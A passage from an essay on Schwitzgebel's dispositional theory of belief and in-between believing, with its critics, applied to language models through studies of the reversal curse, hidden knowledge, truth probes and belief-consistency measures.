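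Each disposition also shows only if nothing interferes. Joe has beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer it to a thirsty guest, and may even deny having any. He still believes it is there. Schwitzgebel treats Joe's decision to lie as an excuse, something that stops a disposition from showing without counting against the belief. A blackout would also excuse him, as would a bomb set to explode if he spoke. But if Joe understands the question, isn't lying, faces no outside obstacle and still says he has no beer, the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise it is there.

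Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate all the excused departures from the real ones. As a rough guide, he suggests that an excused departure is limited to a narrow range of circumstances. Once the guest leaves, Joe again thinks and acts like someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. Some cases fall between the two. If Joe knows the fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a beer, his ignorance only partly excuses him, and it is unclear whether he believes there is beer in the fridge.

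### Forgetting a telephone number

When he wrote the 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel was forgetting the telephone number of his last flat in Berkeley. Shortly after moving out, he could recite it easily. Later, recalling it took effort and sometimes failed, and by the time of writing he needed a prompt. He thought he might later be able to pick the number out of a list, and in ten years might not know it at all. At the start he fully believed that this was his old number, and by the end he would have no such belief, but no particular day stands out as the one when he stopped believing it.

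His confidence also fell unevenly. He could be very sure of the number when given the right prompt and completely uncertain otherwise. In the middle of the process, he had lost some of the dispositions of a person who believes that this was the number but kept others.

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, objects to a similar case from the 2001 paper, in which Schwitzgebel gradually forgets the surname of Konstantin, a student who once lived across the hall. Rowbottom points out that even when they were neighbours, Schwitzgebel wouldn't have remembered the name if he had been blind drunk. If failing to recall something in some situations makes a belief in-between, Rowbottom argues, then every belief is in-between. The idea of an excuse seems to answer this objection. Drunkenness interferes with recall only temporarily, and Schwitzgebel would remember the name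 once sober, whereas twenty years later he fails to recall it even when sober.

Rowbottom also suggests that the memory might survive while the belief disappears at a definite moment, when the memory becomes inaccessible. But prompts usually stop retrieving a memory one by one, not all at once. Schwitzgebel might become unable to recall the name unaided but still recognise it for another ten years, and picking either loss as the end of the belief would be arbitrary.

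### Juliet

Forgetting makes a fact harder to recall, whereas Juliet's reactions conflict with what she says. She is a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality convincing and has often defended it sincerely. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more from a black student than from a white or Asian one, although her black students make such comments just as often. The bias affects her marking, and on a hiring committee she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and try to compensate by interpreting black students' comments generously, which sometimes turns into condescension.

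If someone asks which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can rightly say that she believes the races are equally intelligent. But when a black student asks a friend whether to take Juliet's class, the friend can fairly reply that Juliet doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. Schwitzgebel compares her to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to be unstable after a print job. He might call it stable if his son wanted to play games on it during a flight, and unstable if a friend wanted to print her dissertation. To describe it carefully, he would say only when it is likely to crash.

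Other philosophers give definite verdicts on cases like this. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler connect belief with thoughtful judgement, which implies that Juliet believes in equality. Gendler calls the automatic reactions that conflict with such a belief "aliefs". Schwitzgebel replies that thought and habit are too mixed up to separate in this way. Habits respond to evidence. For example, a person who starts parking in a new place may soon turn the right way out of the office without thinking. Considered opinions can be stubborn, and he suspects that many liberals would be slow to change their minds about race and intelligence if good evidence against equality appeared. Juliet's bias also includes explicit judgements, such as which applicant is the most capable.

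David Hunter holds that people can have beliefs they judge to be false, which suggests that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent. Schwitzgebel says he would lean this way if he had to choose, because her everyday conduct matters most to the people around her. But this view leaves out how she argues and what she concludes when she weighs the evidence.

Another possibility is that she believes both things. Anyone who says this has to explain that she acts like an egalitarian in some respects and not in others. Schwitzgebel thinks that after this explanation, saying she has two contradictory beliefs adds only confusion. His theory also rules out her having both beliefs, because the two stereotypes conflict and nobody could match both well.

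### Judging something and believing it

Schwitzgebel distinguishes a judgement, which happens at a particular moment, from a standing belief, which a person has even while asleep or thinking about something else. When Juliet considers the evidence and concludes that the races are equal, she makes a judgement. That judgement can be wholehearted and still leave many of her other dispositions unchanged.

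Ben, another of his characters, learns from an email that the bridge on his drive to work is about to close for a month. He realises at once that he needs a different route. The next day he drives towards the bridge and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge, and he does the same the day after. He also forgets to allow extra time, and he persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning without noticing that his new route goes past the cleaner's. His judgement when he read the email was correct and sincere, but it had little effect on what he did afterwards.

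A judgement usually has these effects so quickly that people don't notice a second step. If someone tells Schwitzgebel that John has replaced Georgia as head of his department, he will take his questions to John, leave him forms to sign and look for him in the head's office. He thinks we should find it somewhat amazing how easily this happens. When a belief involves a person's whole way of life, these effects take time and work. Schwitzgebel sincerely says that he values family over work, but he leaves home early, comes back late and gets more pleasure from his rising prestige than from his son's successes at school. He concludes that he "kind of" believes that family is more important.

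He has a practical reason for refusing to call every sincere judgement a belief. If Juliet's judgements determined what she believed, she could conclude that she had no racist beliefs just by reviewing her opinions, without looking at how she treats people.

Even though Ben forgets to leave early, his wife could reasonably tell him that he knows the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel thinks she would be right, although most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it. In his view, knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency, and Ben has the capacity to use the fact without a reliable tendency to use it. If so, a speaker who did not fully believe something may still have known it.

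### Why being unsure is different

Many people who are neither firm believers nor firm disbelievers are unsure. If Joe is unsure whether he has any beer, he tells his guest that he'll check, and he isn't very surprised to find none. A degree of confidence between 0 and 1 describes his state well. Schwitzgebel accepts that low confidence is one way of falling short of a belief, but he thinks it misdescribes Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. At lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs and sincerely denies that Adam has a similar problem. When Adam slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his denials.

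We can see the difference by adding some bets to the story. One bet pays Geraldine £1 if Adam smokes marijuana and costs her £2 if he doesn't. The other pays her £1 if he doesn't smoke and costs her £2 if he does. Suppose that her confidence that he smokes is 0.6 all day. The bets are then worth the following amounts to her:

bet that he smokes = 0.6 × £1 − 0.4 × £2 = −£0.20

bet that he doesn't = 0.4 × £1 − 0.6 × £2 = −£0.80

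She should refuse both bets, whenever anyone offers them. But if her confidence varies as the crime witness's did, from 0.95 when Adam comes home to 0.05 at lunch, she doesn't treat the question like a coin toss at either time. She should accept the first bet at night and the second at lunch, when each is worth £0.85 to her.

Rowbottom thinks that degrees of belief can still explain such cases if they are allowed to vary. A person's confidence in a statement depends on her background information, so it can be 0 given some information and 1 given other information without inconsistency. He suggests that in-between believing might be a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context. Mood could also change a person's degree of belief. Antonio, from the 2001 paper, feels sure in church that a divine force guides the world, but not at other times. Rowbottom warns that a strong feeling is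 not the same as a strong belief, since people feel little about things they take for granted. But if Antonio's willingness to bet on God's existence rose and fell with his mood, his degree of belief would be changing, even if he had no good reason to change it.

Rowbottom's proposal resembles an access table with a different credence in each row. Schwitzgebel objects that it can't describe a person's overall attitude. Suppose Juliet is mowing the lawn, alone and not thinking about racial equality. If her belief shifts with the situation, it is hard to say what she believes now, but it would be odd to say that she has no belief about the races until she stops mowing. We need to know what Juliet is doing at the moment to say whether she is jogging, but not to say what she believes. He adds that she can show both sides of her attitude at once, as when she marks a black student's essay on intellectual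 equality and agrees with its conclusion but undervalues the essay.

Rowbottom could reply that while Juliet is mowing, it is already true that she would be confident of equality in a debate and much less confident in front of a class. This seems right, but it describes her dispositions instead of giving her a single degree of belief while she mows. The essay is a problem only if her confidence changes over time. An access table can have separate rows for assessing an argument and the student who wrote it, just as it can separate Ron's chess moves from his advice about chess.

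Rowbottom gives another case in which a mixed pattern seems to hide a definite belief. A skater moves warily, shudders and tells himself that the ice is dangerously thin, but he doesn't warn anyone or object when others say it is safe, because he is a prankster who would love to see someone fall in. Schwitzgebel agrees that the prankster believes the ice is thin, because malice excuses his silence. Juliet has no such excuse, since she isn't trying to fool anyone and many of her biased reactions are private. Rowbottom also asks how anyone could measure the proportion of dispositions that a person has if the list never ends. That is a good objection to scoring how far someone believes something, but Schwitzgebel leaves the assessment to the judgement of whoever is describing the person.

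### Do beliefs have to be stored?

Dispositionalists take no position on what produces the pattern of dispositions, whereas representationalists identify a belief with a stored representation. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, says that representationalists have trouble with in-between cases because a representation is either stored or not, and it is unclear what storing half of one would mean.

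Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, answer that this confuses storage with access. Someone who has forgotten a name may still have it in memory but recall it in response to fewer prompts, and experiments could find out which prompts still work. They think Juliet has a racist belief and an egalitarian belief in separate stores. Her speech and conscious planning draw on the egalitarian belief, while the racist one guides her less reflective behaviour. On their account, Juliet has the racist belief even while arguing for equality.

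Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that dispositions can't explain behaviour in the way that beliefs do. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and they think the corresponding event for belief is the activation of a representation. In one of their examples, people asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a set of playing cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both groups are picking out the same cards. They explain this by the structure of what people represent, since the second task adds the step of handling "not". They think a dispositionalist can only report that one belief about the task goes with faster sorting than the other.

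Their psychological evidence includes an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith (1959). Participants did the boring task of turning knobs and then agreed to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those who were paid $1 for this later said they liked the task more than those who were paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but the people who got $1 had lied for almost nothing. This conflicted with their belief that they were good people, and they unconsciously removed the conflict by coming to believe the task was fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think Geraldine is harsh towards her friend for a similar reason, because the talk about teenagers and drugs activates both of her beliefs about Adam and she relieves the discomfort by condemning someone else.

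Schwitzgebel doesn't deny that structures inside people explain what they do. He compares representationalists to someone who insists that every extravert must have an internal switch set to "E". There may be such a switch, and there may be a representation behind every belief, but he sees no need to include them in the definitions of extraversion and belief. If psychologists found good evidence that someone like Juliet has contradictory representations, he would accept that she has them. But he denies that this would give her contradictory beliefs, because the mind contains representations, such as those in the early stages of vision, that nobody counts as beliefs.

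The card experiment is good evidence that people represent their instructions in a structured way, but a dispositionalist can accept that. The knob experiment is weaker evidence about belief because it relied on people's ratings of the task. Schwitzgebel warns that questionnaires measure what people say rather than how they generally act, and the people who got $1 might still have avoided turning any more knobs. On the other hand, calling Geraldine in-between doesn't explain why she was so hard on her friend, and we would need to find the cause whatever the right definition of belief is.

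Philosophers also disagree about which representations people have stored. A person who believes that there are eight planets seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that people should usually confirm something they have stored faster than something they have to infer, though they admit that reaction times alone can't settle the question. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, still counts the question among the main problems for representationalism, because a person could have a huge number of nearly equivalent representations of the same fact.

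### Moore and Botterill's objections

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue that the in-between cases are "a mixed bag". Forgetting Konstantin's name is a problem of access, while Antonio has contradictory beliefs. Ben and Juliet each have a conscious belief that conflicts with information they can't directly access in conscious thought. Moore and Botterill compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they can't see an object but still walk around it. They say that describing all these people as partly matching a stereotype neglects important differences.

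This is not entirely fair, because the 2002 paper lists several patterns, including partial forgetting, self-deception and failing to draw an obvious conclusion. But Schwitzgebel groups the cases mainly by which dispositions are present or missing, whereas Moore and Botterill group them by cause. Someone who wanted to help Ben remember the bridge, or help Juliet mark fairly, would need to know the cause.

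Their more general objection is that most beliefs have no typical pattern of behaviour. Socrates believed that his cup contained hemlock, and he drank it. One person who believes it is 6.30 in the morning goes back to sleep, while another jumps out of bed to catch a train. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena seems to lead to little behaviour beyond saying so when asked. What people do depends on everything else in their minds, and Moore and Botterill conclude that a belief is information, which a person can use in endless ways.

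Schwitzgebel allows a stereotype to include other mental states, so the disposition in his example is to go to the fridge if one wants a beer. Moore and Botterill think that for most beliefs a list of such dispositions would become hopelessly complicated. Schwitzgebel had already said that nobody could finish the list, and that people can recognise a pattern without spelling it out. The Napoleon belief also involves more dispositions than Moore and Botterill suggest. Someone who has it would be surprised to read that Napoleon died in Paris, and could conclude that he died on an island. The examples don't settle whether the surprise is an effect of the belief, as Moore and Botterill would say, or whether the tendency to feel it is part of the belief itself, as Schwitzgebel would say.

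On Juliet, the two sides agree more than their definitions suggest. Moore and Botterill say that having a representation doesn't settle what a person really believes, and that sometimes there is no clear-cut answer. By contrast, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say outright that Juliet believes both things.

### What each account describes

An access table and the label "in-between" describe different things about a person. The crime witness's table lists the information she uses at the line-up and with the police artist, so it explains where each answer comes from. It doesn't show whether, overall, she believes that the criminal had a beard. Schwitzgebel's account describes her overall as in between believing it and not believing it. But the second witness, who sketches a beard and picks out clean-shaven men, is also in between, so we can't predict what either of them will do from the label alone.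 A useful description has to add the details, and for these two people many of the details would be the rows of their tables.

Other details would not fit in Elga and Rayo's tables, because the rows cover situations in which a person chooses what to do or say. Juliet's surprise at a clever student is part of the evidence about what she believes, but she doesn't choose to be surprised. Schwitzgebel says that once such dispositions are fully described, "the case is closed", and there is no further fact about what she believes. A representationalist could reject that view and still use the tables while looking for the stored beliefs behind them.

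For the glue assistant, the details would include naming Alder when an employee asks which glues must not touch food, and approving Alder when an employee asks about it directly. Schwitzgebel notes that people often have the opposite trouble. He could confirm the surnames of many college acquaintances if someone suggested them, but couldn't recall them himself. The assistant recalls Alder unaided but gets the yes-or-no question wrong, so its answers don't fit the usual explanation of fading memory, that recognising a fact is easier than recalling it.

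## Does what a language model can state depend on how it is asked?

Elga and Rayo's Jack could get from Beatrice Ogden's name to her flat but not from her flat to her name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave that name to a similar one-way failure they found in language models. They asked GPT-4, one of OpenAI's models, about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though they asked ten times for each pair and counted a single right answer as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

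GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, and the researchers didn't know exactly what text it had been trained on. So they also trained an older model, GPT-3, on invented facts. Thirty of these facts put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and another 30 put the name first. The training used 30 wordings of each fact, always in the same order. When a question gave the description from a description-first fact, the model answered with the right name 96.7% of the time. When a question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For name-first facts, the figures were 50.0% in the original order and zero in reverse. Given the description from a name-first fact, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one.

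Berglund and colleagues suggest that this comes from the way models learn. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but it doesn't make A more likely after B. GPT-4 could reverse a statement when the statement was in its prompt, so the problem isn't a failure of logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with a controlled experiment. It traces the failures to the order of the training text and finds no sign that the models misunderstood inverse relations. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

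People also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as their GPT-3 results. They also cite evidence from Grosse and colleagues (2023) that the order of the two languages in the training text matters when models learn to translate. This evidence doesn't show whether a model would answer the same factual question differently in English and in Spanish. An access table would record such a difference by giving each language its own row.

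### Direct and reverse questions in newer models

Reverse questions are still harder for newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the article mentions Oasis first, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is a direct question, and "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" is a reverse question.

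They distinguish having a fact from being able to use it. In their terms, a model encodes a fact if it can either complete the passage where the fact originally appeared or answer a question placed at the end of that passage. It knows the fact if it can answer all four of a set of separate questions, two direct and two reverse, in different wordings. The model attempts each test eight times and passes if more than half of the answers that the researchers could mark as right or wrong are right. By this standard, Jack encodes the fact about Beatrice Ogden but doesn't know it.

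GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to state between a quarter and a third of them. Failures were most common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among the facts it encoded, it could state 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones.

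Jack has no answer when his memory fails, but the models nearly always gave one. Fewer than 5% of their answers were missing, too vague or otherwise impossible to mark. Calderon and colleagues had told the models to reply with only the answer, which probably discouraged them from admitting ignorance. A model's confident wrong answer may reflect only a failure of recall, as Jack's silence does. The glue assistant's yes could be such an answer.

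Among the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it could answer direct questions about 82.9% and reverse questions about 74%. The gap between direct and reverse questions was much wider for GPT-4, but the two studies used different facts, so the figures don't show exactly how much models have improved. When GPT-5 could write out its reasoning before answering, its gap shrank from nine percentage points to two. In models designed to reason this way, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't know, and at most a fifth of the facts that they hadn't encoded.

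Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already encoded. The model might instead work out the answer from other facts, and a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out. But their explanation is simpler, because a question about where Oasis first played doesn't call for a chain of deductions. The search they describe also resembles how people look for an English word ending in "mt" and eventually arrive at "dreamt".

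Changing only the wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. The comparisons used overall scores, so wording may still matter for particular facts. But the result suits access tables well, because Elga and Rayo want conditions coarse enough to be systematic. A table with rows for direct questions, reverse questions and questions with time to reason would help predict how a model will handle a new fact, without a row for every sentence. These rows would describe unequal access, but they couldn't show whether a model keeps a fact and its reverse in separate places, because Calderon and colleagues recorded only what the models wrote.

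### Producing an answer and judging one

Calderon and colleagues also gave the models four answers to choose from, and reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers infer that the models had learned the connection in both directions but couldn't always produce the answer. Multiple choice is also easier because a model can sometimes rule out the three wrong answers without recalling the right one.

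This makes the reversal curse a less likely explanation of the glue assistant's mistake. Suppose the assistant learned about Alder from a page headed "Glues that must not touch food", with the names underneath. The list question follows the order of the page, while "Is Alder glue safe on food containers?" reverses it, so it might seem that the reversal curse would explain a wrong answer to the second question. But that question already mentions both Alder and food, so the assistant only has to judge how they are related, not produce either of them, and order seems to matter much less for judging. If the page were in the assistant's prompt, order should hardly matter at all.

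Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the difference between producing and judging for three smaller models, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They collected 1,000 answers from each model to each of about 1,700 questions and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then scored how well the model could tell right answers from wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer ranks above the wrong one ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

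They ranked the answers in several ways, including by the probability that the model would produce each answer and the probability that it would call the answer true if asked. They also used a probe, a small separate program that estimates from the model's internal state whether an answer is correct. They trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

In one example, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

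| Answer | Right or wrong | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Right | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | Wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | Wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | Wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

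Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of producing each one puts the right answer first in three of the eight pairs, so K is 0.375. Ranking them by the model's probability of calling each one true does so in five pairs, so K is 0.625. Ranking them by the probe's scores does so in all eight, so K is 1.

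If Gemma answered "BMW" and was then asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it would almost certainly answer yes. But it would almost certainly also answer yes to "BMW" and "BMW Group", so its agreement is weak evidence that it can tell the right company from the wrong one. A user who asked only about "Volvo Buses" would not discover this, and might conclude that Gemma had known the right answer all along.

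Across all questions, judging did better than producing for every model and type of question, and the probe did better still. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best measure based on the model's outputs, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

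Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. Elga and Rayo's tables have no obvious place for it, because the model isn't choosing what to do or say when a probe reads its internal state. The finding shows that the model contains the information in a form that a simple program can extract, but not that the model can use it or stores it separately. Calderon and colleagues suspect that the right prompt would elicit some knowledge that seems hidden, which would then belong in a row for a prompt that nobody had tried yet.

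### One store or several?

Researchers can examine a language model's internal states in ways they can't examine Jack's. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admitted they couldn't tell a badly organised memory from a faulty search of it, but researchers can compare a model's internal states as it retrieves the same fact in different ways.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that had overcome the reversal curse. During training, they sometimes hid words in a sentence, including the name at the beginning, and had the models fill them in, rather than always having them predict the next word. On facts about invented celebrities, Google's Gemma 3 then answered 45.0% of reverse questions correctly, and BERT, an older type of model, answered 86.4%. Both scored zero when the training never required them to fill in the name at the beginning.

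In both models, the internal states for the two directions of a fact were far apart. They should have been close together if the models had learned each fact as a single item that they could reach from either end. Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether the difference between a fact and its reverse had a recognisable pattern, as it should if the models had learned a general way of reversing facts. In Gemma, a simple classifier couldn't tell this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts. In BERT, the classifier mostly confused it with the difference between two facts about the same subject. The researchers conclude that the models learned the reverse of each fact as a second entry.

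This is the best evidence here for separate stores, but it isn't decisive. The researchers read each state just as the model was about to answer. Since the forward and reverse questions have different answers, the states would differ somewhat even if the model had consulted the same record for both. The tests could also detect only linear relationships, and the models were small. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised another small model's success rate on reversals from almost zero to 50% by changing its training data. But a better score doesn't show how the model stores the facts, as Coda-Forno and colleagues found with theirs.

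The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports Anthropic's finding that its model Claude uses one mechanism to answer that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. Claude gets the fact right both ways, but according to the report, the two mechanisms aren't connected. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review that asking what a model really thinks may be like asking what a book really thinks when it praises pizza on one page and pasta on another.

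If the two mechanisms are unconnected, a change to one needn't affect the other, and Claude could say that bananas are yellow while denying that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. That would be much like the glue assistant's contradiction. But Claude's mechanisms agree about bananas, so the finding shows how a contradiction could arise without being an example of one. It also doesn't settle how many times Claude stores the colour of bananas, because two unconnected mechanisms could still draw on the same stored fact.

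The finding does not fully support Batson's comparison with a book, because creatures that have beliefs also commonly use separate mechanisms for separate tasks. The patient D.F., for example, could use the angle of a slot to post a card but could not describe that angle.

Conflicting contents do not need separate stores either. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short stories in which Anna believes that a cup is blue when it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup. The researchers found that the models hold the colour for either answer in a shared part of their internal state, while a separate mechanism selects whether to report the colour Anna believes or the real one. The paper's project page gives results for three models. When the researchers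 located the part that carried the colour for one kind of question and used it to alter the answer to the other kind, the answer moved 87–95% of the way to the new colour. The selecting mechanisms had little effect outside their own kind of question.

A model can therefore keep two incompatible colours apart by controlling which one it reads. Lewis similarly thought that fragments of belief might be separated by how a person uses information. But these colours came from the prompt, and a model may handle facts from its training differently. It can also believe that the cup is red and that Anna thinks it is blue without contradicting itself.

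### Is there a common mark of truth?

A model could store facts in many separate places and still mark the true ones in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask whether a model has an internal state that works like such a mark. They give four conditions the state would have to meet to count as belief-like, each of which it could meet to a greater or lesser degree.

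The first condition is accuracy. On subjects that a model should be well informed about, the claims it marks as true should mostly be true. The second is coherence. The marks shouldn't contradict each other or change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe that was more than 80% accurate on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probe had apparently picked up a feature that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

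The third condition, uniformity, requires that the same method of reading the mark work across different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. The fourth, use, requires that the model use the mark in producing its answers. Researchers can test this by changing the mark and seeing whether the answers change. In Herrmann and Levinstein's invented example, someone pushes a model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain.

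Uniformity matters most for fragmentation. If a model tracked the truth about cities in one way and the truth about numbers in another, Herrmann and Levinstein would say it had beliefs in some sense, but no single internal state that served as belief. They cite weak evidence that some models are like this. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers look for a direction, meaning a fixed way of combining those numbers, that separates true sentences from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that this direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere between perfect uniformity and none, and note that better methods might reveal a common pattern where current ones show several.

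Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four conditions. Large models distinguished true sentences from false ones well, and altering their internal states along the directions the probes found reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. When the researchers trained their probes on varied material, the directions were consistent across topics, which is evidence for uniformity.

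These results weaken the claim that a model has a completely different way of tracking truth for every topic, but they don't show that it stores each fact only once. Researchers normally take a reading by giving the model a complete statement, such as one that names both Tom Cruise and his mother. The model can mark that statement as true without being able to supply his name when given only hers. A probe trained on many subjects shows that one shared direction exists, but the model may have others that matter only for particular subjects.

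Even when a direction is shared, a probe's reading of a sentence can depend on related sentences that come before it, as Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. A reading taken while the glue assistant lists dangerous glues might show that it marks "Alder is safe on food containers" as false, but the list already gives good reason to expect that. To find out whether the same mark is present when the assistant approves Alder, the shop would need a reading from that conversation.

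## Are language models' answers and actions stable enough to count as beliefs?

A probe can show that a model's internal state distinguishes true statements from false ones. On a dispositional account of belief, this does little to show what the model believes, because belief depends on how the model tends to respond. Schwitzgebel applies his dispositional account to AI in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He calls it superficialism because it makes belief depend only on facts near the surface, such as what someone does, says, feels and concludes. On this view, an alien who recoiled from plaid dungarees, refused to buy them and thought less of anyone who wore them would believe that they were hideous, whatever was inside its head.

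The feelings are hard to apply to AI, because researchers disagree about whether any AI system could have them. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces belief*, a state with the behavioural profile of belief that leaves open whether consciousness is present. A system with no conscious experience could have many beliefs*, though in the ordinary sense it would be at best in between believing and not believing. A language model might have the belief* that P if it meets five conditions:

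1. It consistently states P when someone asks directly about P.
2. It often states P, or something that fits with P, when P is relevant to another question.
3. It rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies something that obviously follows from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* obviously imply Q, and Q matters to what it is writing, it commonly states Q or becomes more likely to state it later.
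5. These tendencies are fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against P.

Schwitzgebel deliberately keeps the conditions imprecise, and thinks a model need only meet them well enough for the purpose at hand. Under these conditions, the glue assistant doesn't have the belief* that Alder is unsafe, because it says Alder is safe when an employee asks directly. It doesn't have the belief* that Alder is safe either, because it denies this whenever someone asks for a list.

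In early 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models generally failed these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. On 11 March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, explaining that manganese is number 25 and iron is number 27. Then it listed the elements in order, with iron at 26 and cobalt at 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. But he found the models very stable on widely shared facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

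A fairly simple explanation for the reply about cobalt is that Claude gave its first answer before writing out the sequence and its last answer afterwards. A model that reasons first would have the sequence written out before it answered, and Calderon and colleagues found that such reasoning recovers many facts that a model can't state straight away. So the example is weak evidence about models that reason first. The verdict also predates every model from late 2025 and 2026.

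### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, examined whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something could predict its answers to many different questions. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social-science experiment and predicted whether condition A or condition B would have the higher average result.

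The model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the thing was, once as a number, once as one of five ranges, and once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for a decision under stated terms. Four gave a probability at which to say yes, four gave how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be relative to the other, and four offered a bet.

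Smolin and Wilder matched the terms so that a consistent decision-maker would treat them alike. Suppose a bet pays *r* points if the patient has the disease and costs one point if not. If *p* is the probability of disease, then

expected gain = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*)

This is positive when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (*r* + 1). A bet that pays two points is therefore worth taking when *p* is above 33.3%, which matches an instruction to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 33.3%. The other terms corresponded to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

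Smolin and Wilder call the model's degree of belief *z*, a number between 0 and 1 that they infer from its answers. They assume that the probabilities it reports scatter around *z*:

reported probability ~ Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ)

This is a bell-like or skewed spread of values whose average is *z*, and a larger φ keeps the reports closer to *z*. For each yes-or-no decision, they assume that

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*

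The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Each prompt has its own α and β, and β has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. Suppose α is 2.77 and β is 2 for the plain screening question. A model would then recommend screening 16% of the time if its *z* were 0.1, 50% of the time if it were 0.2, and 94% of the time if it were 0.5. A larger β would make the switch from no to yes more abrupt.

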